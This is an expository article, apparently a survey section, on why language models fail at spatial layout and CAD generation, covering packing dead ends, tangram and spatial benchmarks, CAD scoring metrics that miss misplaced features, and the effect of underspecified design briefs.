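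The result doesn't rule out an internal representation, since a model could use one to write each step. The task also involves no measurements. An umbrella remains recognisable if the J is slightly off-centre, but a lid with the same error may not close.

Written steps don't help every model. Pan and colleagues found that asking for them raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on viewpoint questions by 32 points but lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, by 16. Written steps also depend on accurate input, which models that misread BedBench's pictures didn't have.

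## Why do placements that are each valid add up to an invalid layout?

A model can track every position correctly and still produce a layout that is impossible to complete. Checking whether an object fits involves only that object and the space currently available. But each object takes space that later ones may need, so a valid placement can leave no way to place the rest.

### Three parts in a cavity

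Suppose three flat parts measuring 6 × 4, 6 × 3 and 4 × 7 have to fit in a cavity 10 units wide and 7 tall. Their areas add up to 24 + 18 + 28 = 70, exactly the area of the cavity. The parts fit if the 4 × 7 part is upright at one end and the other two are stacked in the remaining 6 × 7 space.

Now suppose the designer starts by standing the 6 × 4 part in a corner, 4 wide and 6 tall. This is valid because the part lies inside the cavity and overlaps nothing. The 4 × 7 part then goes in beside it, which is also valid. The free area is now 18, exactly the area of the last part, but it is split into a strip 2 wide and 7 tall and another 4 wide and 1 tall. The last part is 3 wide at its narrowest, so it fits in neither strip.

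The first placement caused the failure because it left a 1-unit gap above the part. No part is thin enough to fill that gap, and the layout has no area to spare. A check for overlaps would pass the first two placements and report a problem only at the third. If the cavity were 11 units wide, the same first placement would work, because the three parts could stand side by side and take up 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 units.

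If parts can only sit at whole-unit positions and rotate in quarter turns, the three parts have 34, 41 and 23 possible positions inside the cavity, or 32,062 combinations. Only four of these combinations are valid layouts, and they are mirror images of one another. Of the 34 legal positions for the 6 × 4 part, 30 appear in no valid layout.

Each added part multiplies the number of combinations. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (Zhao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) estimates at least 7! × 100⁶, or about 5 × 10¹⁵, ordered ways to put together the seven pieces of a tangram, most of them invalid.

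Packing problems of this kind are NP-hard. Checking a finished layout is quick, but no known method always finds a valid one quickly, and exact methods can take exponentially longer as the number of parts grows. These limits describe the worst cases. A program can go through 32,062 arrangements in a moment, and simple rules of thumb pack many large sets well. NP-hardness therefore helps explain why layouts with dozens of parts are difficult for anyone, but not why a model fails with three parts.

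### What writing in order does

Once a model has placed the 6 × 4 part upright in the corner, it has to fit every later part around it, unless written reasoning or a failed check leads the model to start again.

A model that foresees the whole arrangement can write out a good layout in any order, but if its foresight is poor, nothing corrects an early mistake. Training can make this worse. *Repurposing 3D Generative Model for Autoregressive Layout Generation* (2026) describes this problem in a model that is not a language model but also arranges objects one at a time. During training, the model continues from correct partial layouts, but in use it continues from its own imperfect ones, and early errors carry over into everything that follows.

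In an experiment with LEGO, avoiding collisions depended heavily on which earlier part the model chose to attach each new part to. *BriConstrain* (Magar, Hertz and colleagues, 2026) used language models that write a build part by part, giving each new part's type, then the earlier part it attaches to, then how it attaches. Without help, BrickNet-14B produced collision-free builds in 31% of attempts. When software blocked colliding attachments before the model could write them, the share rose only to 47%, because the model might already have chosen an earlier part with no free place left. When the software also ruled out those parts, the share rose to 91%. A second collision checker gave lower figures (26%, 39% and 64%) but the same pattern.

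A LEGO build has no outer boundary, so if one spot is full, the next brick can usually go elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues tested placement within a boundary, using small models trained to place rectangles inside a region described in text. Every problem had a solution. The table shows how often all the pieces ended up inside the region without overlapping. The ranges cover different settings of each method.

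| Method | Pieces fill under 30% of the region | Pieces fill at least 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One piece at a time, with a filter against overlaps | 52–59% | 1–2% |
| The same, with further training that rewards good layouts | 90–94% | 13–30% |
| One piece at a time, with a search through possible continuations | 95–96% | 51–54% |
| All pieces at once (diffusion) | 89–97% | 16–22% |

As the argument from writing order predicts, the filter against overlaps was almost useless in the tight regions, where looking ahead helped most. But the filtered models also failed in about half of the roomy cases, where dead ends should be rare. Most of their layouts had no overlaps, so the models probably failed by putting pieces outside the region.

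Placing pieces in order doesn't seem to be the only cause of these failures. The diffusion model starts from random noise and adjusts all the pieces together, yet it also failed on about four out of five tight problems. Tight spaces are hard for both approaches, but a model that writes the layout in order also can't revise its early choices.

### Three levels of spatial problem

The *Spatial Competence Benchmark* tests general models on problems where the parts of an answer depend on one another. Its 285 problems have three levels:

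- Axiomatic problems ask what follows from formal rules, such as which edges must exist if the corners have certain labels.
- Constructive problems ask for an object that meets several conditions at once, such as a dome of LEGO bricks that neither overlap nor float.
- Planning problems ask for a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next.

The models return coordinates, lists of edges or actions, and a program or a physics simulation checks them. The three models, all from late 2025, used their highest reasoning settings and had one attempt at each problem. The table shows their average scores in percent. The scores in brackets are for when they could use Python and web search.

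| Level | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiomatic | 49.3 (56.0) | 81.3 (74.6) | 74.7 (70.7) |
| Constructive | 30.2 (34.5) | 51.4 (63.7) | 51.9 (66.9) |
| Planning | 27.5 (19.7) | 39.0 (62.6) | 50.0 (41.7) |

Unaided scores fall from level to level, but they vary widely between tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 100% on planning how to reshape terrain so that rain collects in lakes, and many of these problems can be solved in one step by carving a basin. All three models scored zero on planning a series of blasts to level a hilly site, where rock from each blast rolls downhill and changes the ground for the next.

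The developers had another language model sort the low-scoring answers into five types of failure. Locally plausible but globally broken answers were the most common type for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one problem, the model had to divide a square into given shapes with two lines. It reasoned correctly about the number of pieces and drew two valid lines, but one piece had four sides instead of the required five. GPT-5.2 more often returned an empty answer or declined the task, and these responses made up 68% of its failures without tools.

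These labels are only a rough guide. The judge had to give each answer exactly one label, and on one task it was told to use "local" whenever a large share of the triangles was wrong. Such an answer may also contain many local errors.

In one task that comes close to real design work, the model has to design a cage with an inner height of 700 mm for a printer that can only build parts 50 mm high. Many models divide 700 by 50 and cut the cage into 14 slices. Each slice fits the printer, but some contain no horizontal bar, so they are just loose vertical stubs. The reference solution uses ten parts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored zero on this task with and without tools.

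### Seven pieces with no room to spare

Like the cavity, a tangram leaves no spare area, because its five triangles, square and parallelogram must fill an outline exactly. *TangramPuzzle* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) collects 668 tangram configurations and sets two problems for each. In the easier one, the model receives the coordinates of the assembled pieces and picks the matching outline from four pictures. In the harder one, it receives the outline as both a picture and coordinates, and must place the pieces itself. A program accepts any valid solution.

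The table shows results for four of the models. The last column is the average IoU, where IoU is the area shared by the model's arrangement and the outline divided by the area they cover together.

| Model | Correct outline chosen (%) | Puzzle solved (%) | IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.7 | 21.6 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5 | 0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.1 | 0 | 50.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.2 | 0 | 61.6 |

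The models often came close to the outline by breaking the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the shape of at least one piece in 98% of its attempts. For a U-shaped outline, it stretched two triangles, while GPT-5.2 used an extra square and left out the parallelogram. Gemini 3 Pro kept the shapes intact more often. Its pieces overlapped in 29% of attempts, but in 63% they didn't form a single connected figure, a fault that checking only neighbouring pieces can miss.

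Three human experts solved 46%, 72% and 100% of their puzzles, taking about seven minutes for each. When they failed, they usually left the puzzle unfinished and rarely broke a rule. The experts also rated how close Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers came to a valid solution. The average rating was 4.2 out of 5, so some of the model's failures may be small coordinate errors.

To prevent the models from deforming pieces, Liu and colleagues had them give only a rotation, an optional reflection and a shift for each piece. Software then calculated the corners. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 21.6% to 3.6%, and the other models tested still solved nothing. Liu and colleagues conclude that the complicated answer format wasn't the main obstacle. But the simpler format makes part of the task harder, because a model can no longer copy corners from the outline and has to work out where each one will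 land. The experiment can't separate this difficulty from that of finding an arrangement.

### Errors that multiply

A design can also fail because each step has a small chance of going wrong. If a model places each of 30 parts correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 55% of its layouts will contain no mistake.

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, August 2026) provides the clearest example. It tests 34 models on 84 kinds of task, each of which requires turning a text description with all the dimensions into a working simulation of a machine. A program then compares the result with an expert's version, including how the parts connect and move. Fifty of the tasks involve rigid bodies, from pendulums to robots. The other 34 involve flexible machines, where the model first builds the exact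 geometry of each part and then assembles the parts.

Claude Opus 4.8 got 91.4% of the rigid systems right and GPT-5.2 got 86.0%. For flexible machines, Claude Opus 4.8 built 82.7% of the parts correctly but only 65.4% of the complete assemblies. GPT-5.2 built 80.2% of the parts and 59.6% of the assemblies correctly.

Most of this drop occurs because an assembly needs 1.83 parts on average and one wrong part fails the whole task. If errors were independent, Claude Opus 4.8 would have all the parts it needed for about 0.827^1.83 = 71% of the assemblies, and it actually had them for 70.8%. It assembled 92% of those correctly. The study therefore shows how errors accumulate but provides little evidence about dead ends, since the descriptions specify where everything goes.

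Many models made a typical combination error in one assembly task. A table's position was the centre of its top, so to stand the table on the floor, the models had to raise that point by the height of the feet plus half the thickness of the top. Many used only the height of the feet. With 700 mm feet and a 40 mm top, the feet would extend 20 mm below the floor.

Such errors are hard to notice because the simulation still runs. Among the eight best open models, about 17% of the rigid-body simulations ran without an error message but were wrong. Gerstmayr and colleagues also report that the best model uncovered about as many errors by human experts in the rigid-body tasks and reference solutions as it made itself.

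### How far longer reasoning helps

Good reasoning lets a model revise early choices and can also save a lot of trial and error. In the cavity example, noticing that no part is 1 unit thick rules out all 14 upright positions of the 6 × 4 part at once.

More reasoning stops helping at some point. On the axiomatic problems of the Spatial Competence Benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 4% with output limited to 1,024 tokens, 76% with 32,768 and 73% with 65,536. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 12% to 55% and then stayed there. The developers ran this test only at the easiest level, so it doesn't show how much extra reasoning would help with constructions.

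Telling Gemini 3 Pro to reason through the placement in four steps lowered its success rate on TangramPuzzle from 21.6% to 19.8%. But the ordinary prompt already asked for a step-by-step analysis, so this compares two kinds of reasoning prompt. When the model was given advice based on the best human expert's method, which was to divide the outline into small triangles, its success rate was 18.9%.

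In the mechanics study, reasoning mode raised the scores of three open models on the rigid systems by 5 to 9 points. It lowered the scores of two Qwen models by about 4 points, although one of them wrote 21 times as many tokens.

Models that solve easier grid puzzles can fail at harder versions of them. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved all five instances of the puzzle Tents at each of the three lower difficulty levels, using about 3,000, 7,000 and 14,000 tokens on average. At the hardest level it used about 23,000 and solved none. It also failed all the hardest instances of at least eight other puzzles. These samples are small, at five instances per level. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so stronger models can probably solve harder puzzles.

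### Writing a program to search

Instead of placing the parts itself, a model can write a program that tries many arrangements and keeps the best. This completely solves the problem of the three parts in the cavity. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a more advanced program, written by a model, for packing shapes made of small squares. Before each placement, the program compares every remaining piece in every orientation. It then changes the order of the pieces and the width of the board, packs everything again, and keeps the best result. The argument from writing order no longer applies, because the program can change early placements.

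A program that a model writes to find a layout still has to search well and include all the rules. When the models in the Spatial Competence Benchmark could run Python, GPT-5.2's score for packing boxes rose from 33% to 44%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 69% to 53% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 96% to 75%. The packing task has only nine problems, so these changes are uncertain. On a maze task, models with Python usually wrote an algorithm but did not check the result against all the rules.

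The rules a model writes can be the problem. In *Co-DSL* (2026), a language model describes a scene as relations between objects, and a solver looks for positions that satisfy them. For a tea table with four settings, the model required each cup to be on a placemat and each spoon to be close to the right of its cup. The solver found no error-free layout in the time allowed, and in its best attempt a spoon overlapped a placemat. The scene was correct only after a repair to the model's program.

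## Why do generated CAD parts look right and measure wrong?

A CAD program can run without an error and still build a convincing part with a hole in the wrong place, whereas the solver in the tea-table example at least showed that something was wrong. Such a mistake barely changes the scores researchers use most often.

### From program to score

A language model generates a part by writing a CAD program from a description, a drawing or pictures. A geometry engine runs the program and builds a solid with exact faces, edges and corners. A benchmark then compares this solid with a reference part.

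The simplest measure is the share of programs that run. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as a failure if the program crashes, takes more than 60 seconds or produces empty geometry.

The most common measure of shape is IoU, which compares volumes for solids just as it compared areas for the flat outlines in TangramPuzzle. To calculate it, Wang and colleagues lay a grid of 256 × 256 × 256 small cubes over both parts. They count the cubes that lie in both parts and divide by the number that lie in at least one.

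Chamfer distance measures how far apart the two surfaces are. Software scatters points over both surfaces, P and Q, and finds the distance d from each point to the nearest point on the other surface. It averages these distances in each direction and adds the two averages:

CD = (1/|P|) × Σ d(p, Q) + (1/|Q|) × Σ d(q, P)

Identical surfaces give a distance of zero, apart from a small error because the points are a sample.

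### A bolt hole 8 mm out of place

Suppose the reference part is a 100 × 60 × 10 mm plate with one 6 mm bolt hole, and a model puts the hole 8 mm from its proper place. Without the hole, the plate's volume would be 60,000 mm³, and the hole removes π × 3² × 10, or about 283 mm³. The two plates differ only at the two hole positions, so they share 60,000 − 2 × 283 = 59,434 mm³ and together cover 60,000 mm³. Their intersection over union (IoU) is therefore 0.99, even though the generated plate can't be bolted to the part it was meant for.

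Leaving the hole out altogether gives an even better score, 0.995, because the plates then differ at one position instead of two.

Chamfer distance also misses the error. The wall of the hole makes up only about 1% of the plate's surface, and nearly all the remaining points lie exactly on the other plate's surface. On average, a point on one plate is about 0.03 mm from the other, which is less than the error of a good 3D printer.

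A perfect part can also have a very low IoU. If a model builds the plate correctly but stands it on its long edge, with the same centre as the reference plate, the two share 10,000 mm³ of a combined 110,000 mm³ and the IoU falls to 0.09. IoU depends on how much material is in the wrong place, and a bolt hole involves very little.

Preparing the parts for comparison can hide errors too. Wang and colleagues scale all parts to the same size before computing the Chamfer distance. A plate 25.4 times too large, because the model confused inches with millimetres, would therefore score as well as the correct one. On a 100 mm plate, the cubes in their IoU grid would be about 0.4 mm wide, so the IoU can miss smaller errors.

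### Scores that check the hole

Some newer measures check individual features. CADGenBench, a benchmark on the AI platform Hugging Face, contains 81 tasks based on real mechanical parts (*CADGenBench (Inputs)*). In 49 of them, the system must build a solid from an engineering drawing, and in the other 32 it must change an existing solid. Contestants may use any tool.

According to CADGenBench's *Metrics*, an invalid solid scores 0. For a valid solid built from a drawing, the score is

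0.4 × shape + 0.4 × interface + 0.2 × topology

The shape score combines IoU with a comparison of surface points, and the topology score compares the number of pieces, through-holes and internal voids. The interface score measures whether the part would fit the same fixture as the reference, for example a jig whose two pins go into two bolt holes. Features that must fit the same fixture form a group, and the worst feature determines the group's score. A feature gets full marks if it reaches an IoU of 0.95 within a small region around it, and none at 0.80 or below.

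*Pointer-CAD v2* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares corners, edges and faces one by one, with a tolerance of a thousandth of the part's smallest overall dimension, or 0.01 mm for the plate. A face counts as correct only if all its edges are correct, so a misplaced hole makes three of the plate's seven faces incorrect: the top, the bottom and the wall of the hole.

The table shows what three faulty plates would score, assuming that the hole is the only feature that has to fit a fixture.

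| Plate | IoU | Correct faces | CADGenBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole 8 mm out of place | 0.99 | 4 of 7 | about 0.60 |
| No hole | 0.995 | 4 of 7 | about 0.45 |
| Correct, but standing on its long edge | 0.09 | 0 of 7 | 1 |

The last row differs so much because CADGenBench rotates and shifts each part to match the reference before scoring it, while Qi and colleagues score each part where the model placed it. CADGenBench does not resize the parts.

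Both methods still miss some errors. CADGenBench also lets each group of features shift by up to 1% of the part's size, to allow for imperfect alignment. On the plate that is about 1 mm, so a single hole 1 mm out of place could still get full marks. Qi and colleagues count the share of the reference part's elements that the model reproduced, so extra corners don't lower the score.

At CADGenBench's launch in June 2026, the best score was 0.387, lower than the plate without a hole would get. On the editing tasks, which use different weights, a system can score up to 0.4 by returning the original part unchanged.

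### BenchCAD's first version

*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. The benchmark contains 17,900 CadQuery programs for parts in 106 families, including bevel gears, springs and twist drills. Experts designed a program generator for each family, and for 52 families they took the dimensions from published industrial standards. Software ran every program and discarded those that failed, and an expert then inspected the remaining parts.

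There are four tasks:

- write a program for a part shown in four pictures
- answer numerical questions about a part from pictures
- answer the same questions from the part's program
- edit a program according to an instruction

The general models in the test worked unaided. The questions are about counts, such as the number of teeth on a gear, and ratios, such as the ratio of two diameters. Counts must be exact, but ratios may be off by up to 5%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without reasoning mode.

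| Model | From pictures | From code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.6 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.3 | 51.3 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.4 | 72.6 |
| No picture or code | 37.5 | 22.3 |

The last row shows how much a model can guess. On questions about a part's design parameters, which are the closest to measuring, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.6% with the pictures. The blank-picture baseline was 41.8%, so the pictures gave it almost no advantage. Reasoning mode changed the totals by less than three points.

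Zhang and colleagues conclude that most errors on the picture questions come from visual recognition, which agrees with what Dan found in CueClash. But comparing scores from pictures and code exaggerates the role of vision, because the code may state the answer outright, a problem Luo and colleagues had to remove from GeoGramBench. On questions that required spatial reasoning, switching from pictures to code lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 68.8% to 53.7% but raised GPT-5.3's from 54.8% to 73.1%.

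### From pictures to programs

Writing the program was much harder. The table shows results for general models and for CADEvolve, a small model trained to write CAD programs. The share of operations counts only the operations that Zhang and colleagues consider essential to the part.

| Model | Programs that run (%) | IoU of those that run | IoU with failures as 0 | Essential operations used (%) |
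|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.0 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning mode | 79.8 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 57 |
| GPT-5.3, reasoning mode | 67.5 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 46 |
| o3 | 5.6 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 44 |
| CADEvolve v3 | 92.7 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 37 |

Zhang and colleagues report the IoU of the programs that ran. The column that counts failures as 0 is that IoU multiplied by the share of programs that ran. Of the general models, o3 has the highest reported IoU, but only about one in eighteen of its programs ran, and it ranks last when failures count as 0.

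Wrong orientation accounts for part of the low IoU. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's parts with the reference in all 24 axis-aligned orientations. Using the best match raised the average IoU by only 0.05 for parts whose base sketch lies on the horizontal plane, but by 0.23 and 0.21 for parts sketched on the two vertical planes. GPT-4o had often built roughly the right shape facing the wrong way.

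CADEvolve has the opposite problem. It matched the volume far better than any general model but used the fewest essential operations. Its parts filled roughly the right space, but it often built them differently than the reference program did.

### Simpler operations in place of the right ones

An engineer makes a twisted bracket by extruding a profile while turning it. In one of BenchCAD's examples, the model instead produced two flat brackets at right angles to each other, with no twist between them. In another, GPT-5.3 built the body of a hexagonal bolt but left out the thread and the bevelled edge on top of the head.

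A compression spring had a less obvious fault. The German standard DIN 2095 requires the coils to close up at both ends, where the spring is ground flat so it can stand on a surface. The model recognised the spring and chose the right operation, but it spaced all the coils evenly and used the wrong cross-section. The spring would look right in a picture, but its ends wouldn't be flat.

GPT-5.3 omits some CAD operations much more often than others. Without reasoning mode, it used an extrusion in 83% of the parts whose reference program has one. It included 60% of the required holes, 14% of the revolved shapes, 9% of the bevels and none of the 25 rounded edges. Its recall across all 27 operations averaged 35%, and 32% with reasoning mode.

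These figures overstate the problem for basic shapes. GPT-5.3 used the cylinder command in only 4.5% of the cases where the reference did, but extruding a circle gives the same solid. But a missing bevel or rounded edge usually changes the part.

The hardest 26 families involve operations such as helical sweeps and rules that link several dimensions, such as a gear's size and number of teeth. In Zhang and colleagues' published figures, Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, scores 57.1% on the easy families and 45.5% on the hard ones, and several weaker models do better on the hard ones. These figures contradict their claim that even the strongest reasoning model loses more than 45 points on the hard families.

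### Families the model has never seen

BenchCAD also provides training data. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, first on example programs and then by reinforcement learning. The reward was based 80% on IoU and 20% on essential operations, with a penalty for programs that had errors. Before this training, 14.6% of the model's programs ran and their IoU was almost zero. Afterwards, 98.9% ran, with an IoU of 0.75, far ahead of the much larger general models.

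The researchers then repeated the training without ten of the families and tested the model on those ten. Every program ran, but the IoU was only 0.46, and the programs used 34% of the essential operations. A model trained on all the families reached 0.76 and 99% on the same ten. Reinforcement learning had raised the IoU on the unseen families by only 0.07. The model had learned to write valid programs for any part, but it could build only the kinds of part it had trained on.

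The result applies to a model with about two billion parameters, and a larger one may generalise better. The model had also seen the operations used in the ten families elsewhere in its training data, but not these uses of them.

Cadrille, an older model, shows a similar drop between datasets. Its IoU is 0.92 on DeepCAD, a large collection of parts made by extruding flat sketches, but 0.07 on BenchCAD, where 91% of its programs still ran. The format of the input pictures may explain some of this drop. *CADBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026) found that cadrille and CADEvolve did much worse when the pictures weren't in the format the model had trained on.

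General models have improved quickly since May. On 16 September 2026, Stevenson (2026) reported in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* that the best scores were approaching 100%. But that version of BenchCAD uses IoU, which would also give the plate with the misplaced hole a score of 99%. According to Chen and colleagues, version 2.0 followed on 12 October and added assemblies, engineering drawings and agents. In November, Stevenson (2026) reported in *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 0.835 with tools on version 2.1.

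### Gearboxes that don't turn

A part can also have plausible dimensions and fail to do its job. *CAD-bench*, which its developers presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, tests function directly. Despite the name, it has no connection with BenchCAD or CADBench. Its 17 tasks have four levels:

- three easy tasks, such as a cube
- four medium tasks, such as an L-shaped bracket
- six hard tasks, such as a gear or a small screw
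- four functional tasks, consisting of three gearboxes and a bolt and nut with matching threads

For the gearboxes, the software runs the parts in a physics simulation to check whether they transmit motion. The functional tasks count for 40% of the total score. The table shows the results of 19 runs in which a model wrote the program in one go and 32 in which an agent used tools in a Linux environment.

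| | Models alone | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average, easy tasks | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Average, hard tasks | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Average, functional tasks | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Best total score | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Tools helped most on the hard tasks. No model or agent reached 0.5 on the functional tasks. The best total score for a model alone was 0.599, almost exactly what a model would get by scoring perfectly on the first three levels and zero on the fourth.

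One gearbox has to transmit motion around a right angle. The agents' programs built a solid in 96.9% of attempts, but the average score for function was 4.0%.

The developers also tested their scoring on deliberately faulty parts. One, a rigid bar with axle holes, built without errors and could pass for a gearbox in a rough size comparison, but it scored 0 because nothing in it turns. A flange missing its four bolt holes scored 0.18, compared with 0.34 on a general measure of shape.

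Other faulty parts scored higher. A screw without the socket for the key scored 0.63, although nobody could tighten it, and a flange whose ring of bolt holes was 1 mm too small scored 0.80. *CAD-bench* gives partial credit for each correct property, so an overall score of 0.6 doesn't mean 60% of the parts would work.

### Harder shapes and other inputs

Text2CAD-Bench, from May 2026, tests whether models can build a part from text that gives all the dimensions. Its 600 examples are divided into four levels. The first three go from simple solids to shapes swept along a curve and free-form surfaces, and the fourth has 100 practical objects, such as medical devices and consumer products. Wang and colleagues tested seven general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, along with models specialised in CAD. The models did reasonably well on basic shapes but much worse on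 complex ones.

Each part has two descriptions, one of how it looks and one of the steps to build it, and both state the dimensions. The models did better with the first kind, which imitates how a non-expert would describe the part, even though construction steps are closer to code.

Wang and colleagues intend the two descriptions to define exactly the same solid, but the two in their example differ. One describes an 80 × 50 × 30 mm box with vertical edges rounded to 2 mm. The other gives the corners a radius of 5 mm and then rounds the edges by 2 mm. It also places a 15 mm hole at (20, 25) from the "face origin". If the origin is a corner, the hole lies well inside the face. If it's the centre, as is usual in CadQuery for a centred box, the middle of the hole lies exactly on the edge of the face. A model could follow such a description correctly and still get a low score.

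For the fourth level, another model, GLM-4.6V, grades eight pictures of the outside of each part. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't reliably judge exact dimensions or internal structure.

CADBench, a benchmark from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tests the reverse problem of recovering a program from an existing shape. In May 2026, Doris and colleagues ran eleven systems on 18,000 parts and collected more than 1.4 million programs. The systems received either pictures of a part or a mesh, which represents its surface as many small triangles. When the input was clean, specialised models that read meshes did much better than general models that read pictures, such as Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

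All the systems did worse on parts with more faces, and their ranking depended on the measure. The ranking may have varied partly because Doris and colleagues count a failed program as zero for IoU but leave it out of the Chamfer distance, so a model that only completes easy parts can have a good Chamfer distance. Their surface measure also accepts points within 1% of the part's diagonal, which is 1.2 mm for the plate.

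*StepCAD* (2026) reported lower Chamfer distances than earlier specialised models on all of CADBench's datasets, with reductions of up to 28% on mechanical parts. The model builds each part step by step and uses the geometry to guide a search. Like the other mesh-based models, it takes the part's surface as input, so it doesn't have to estimate sizes from a picture.

### Training for exact dimensions

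Many specialised models can't express exact dimensions because they write short commands from a fixed vocabulary, which allows only a limited number of lengths. With 256 steps for a 100 mm part, for example, neighbouring lengths would be about 0.4 mm apart. Models that write CadQuery don't have this limit, but their programs take about four times as many tokens.

Qi and colleagues designed Pointer-CAD v2 (June 2026) to combine short commands with exact numbers. Before each step, the model writes a plan that lists every length and angle with its unit. For a ring, the plan might define L2 as the inner radius and L3 as 2 × L2, the outer radius. When a command needs a length, the model selects an entry from this list instead of writing digits. If an engineer later changes L2, the outer radius changes with it.

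The researchers trained versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on about 200,000 parts, with plans written by Qwen3, another language model. They compared these versions with general models that wrote CadQuery programs from the same kind of description. The table shows the percentage of the reference part's elements that each model got right.

| Model | Corners | Edges | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
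| Pointer-CAD v2, 1.5 billion parameters | 92.2 | 89.3 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.9 | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.0 | 63.6 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.4 | 52.8 | 52.3 |

The plan and the list both improved the smaller model's accuracy. Its accuracy fell by an average of 27 points when it had to predict numbers directly and software replaced each one with the nearest value in the list. Without a plan, it fell by 13 points. Qi and colleagues attribute this to descriptions often leaving out dimensions the designer has to calculate, such as the 86 mm cavity for an 85 mm board.

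The comparison favours the trained models because the test parts come from the same collection as their training data. A general model also loses points if it builds the correct part in a different position. Pointer-CAD v2 still makes mistakes on very small holes and thin cylinders.

The study also shows that Chamfer distance is a poor guide to exact dimensions. The first Pointer-CAD got 54.8% of the edges right and the second version 86.4%, but the median Chamfer distance fell only from 0.24 to 0.19. CADmium, a model that writes out its dimensions as text, did much better than the first Pointer-CAD on edges, with 74.3% right, but worse on median Chamfer distance, at 0.27.

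A part can have correct dimensions and still violate its design constraints when its parameters change. *CADEngBench* (Singh and Dubey, ICML 2026 workshop) tested this on 40 parts by changing their parameters and using a solver to check whether the constraints still held. For a model trained on CAD data, 39 of the 40 parts compiled, but only 2 passed the test.

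## Why does design without explicit constraints tend to fail?

Singh and Dubey could check whether a part still met its constraints after a change because somebody had written the constraints down. People who ask a language model for a part usually write down very few. The argument that such requests tend to fail has three steps:

1. A brief that leaves out dimensions, the parts the object must connect to, or the manufacturing method allows many different designs, and the model fills the gaps with typical values.
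2. Nobody can check a requirement that nobody has stated, so neither the model nor the user notices when the design breaks it.
3. Stating a requirement in prose doesn't enforce it, because the model can still write a design that breaks it.

Any one of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### What a short brief leaves open

A request for a 100 × 60 × 10 mm plate with a 6 mm bolt hole doesn't specify where the hole goes. If the centre can lie on any whole millimetre at least 4 mm from every edge, there are 93 × 53 = 4,929 possible positions. All of them meet the request, but probably only one lines up with the part the plate bolts to. Without more information, a model will probably choose the middle, where single holes often are. Adding "20 mm from the left edge and 15 mm from the bottom edge" would leave one position.

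Models seem to fall back on such defaults. Zhang and colleagues, who developed BenchCAD, suspect that this is why GPT-4o built so many parts facing the wrong way, since CAD users and online examples usually start a sketch on the horizontal plane. The pictures given to GPT-4o showed which way each part faced, so it seems to have followed the default even when it had the correct information.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of faulty descriptions in *Clarify Before You Draw*. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite some complete descriptions of parts to either omit an important dimension or give one feature two conflicting values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote CadQuery programs from the descriptions. The average Chamfer distance, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.58 on 1,000 complete descriptions and 7.80 on a set of 2,469 descriptions, about half of them faulty.

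Part of this increase comes from selection, because Yuan and colleagues kept a faulty description only if it made their own CAD model's result at least ten times worse. The test therefore shows how much damage harmful gaps do, but not how often gaps are harmful.

A longer brief isn't necessarily more explicit. Yuan and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two descriptions of each shape, one from the older Text2CAD dataset and one of their own, which was about half as long on average. Of the programs Claude wrote from the Text2CAD descriptions, 56.6% produced no valid part, compared with 11.8% for the shorter descriptions. The longer descriptions include scaling factors, rotation angles and shifts that can distract from the shape itself. The comparison favours the new descriptions, though, because most of them entered the dataset only after GPT-5-mini had rebuilt the part from the text alone.

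### Pictures in place of numbers

BenchCAD's editing task shows how much a stated number helps. The model receives a CadQuery program and an instruction, such as to increase a cylinder's radius from 4.5 to 5.85, and has to change the program accordingly. The score measures how much of the difference between the original part and the target the model has removed:

(IoU(result, target) − IoU(original, target)) / (1 − IoU(original, target))

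Negative values count as 0. If the part is a plain cylinder, the original has an IoU of (4.5 / 5.85)² = 0.59 with the target. Returning it unchanged scores 0, the correct radius scores 1, and a radius of 5.5 (IoU 0.88) scores 0.72.

With written instructions, GPT-5.3 in reasoning mode averaged 0.865 over 748 edits and GPT-4o averaged 0.615. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the instructions for 100 of those edits with pictures of the finished part from four sides, the four OpenAI models they tested scored between 0.04 and 0.34. Scores fell to almost zero on edits that changed a dimension and on complicated rebuilds. The models kept some ability to add or remove a feature, since a picture shows whether a hole is there.

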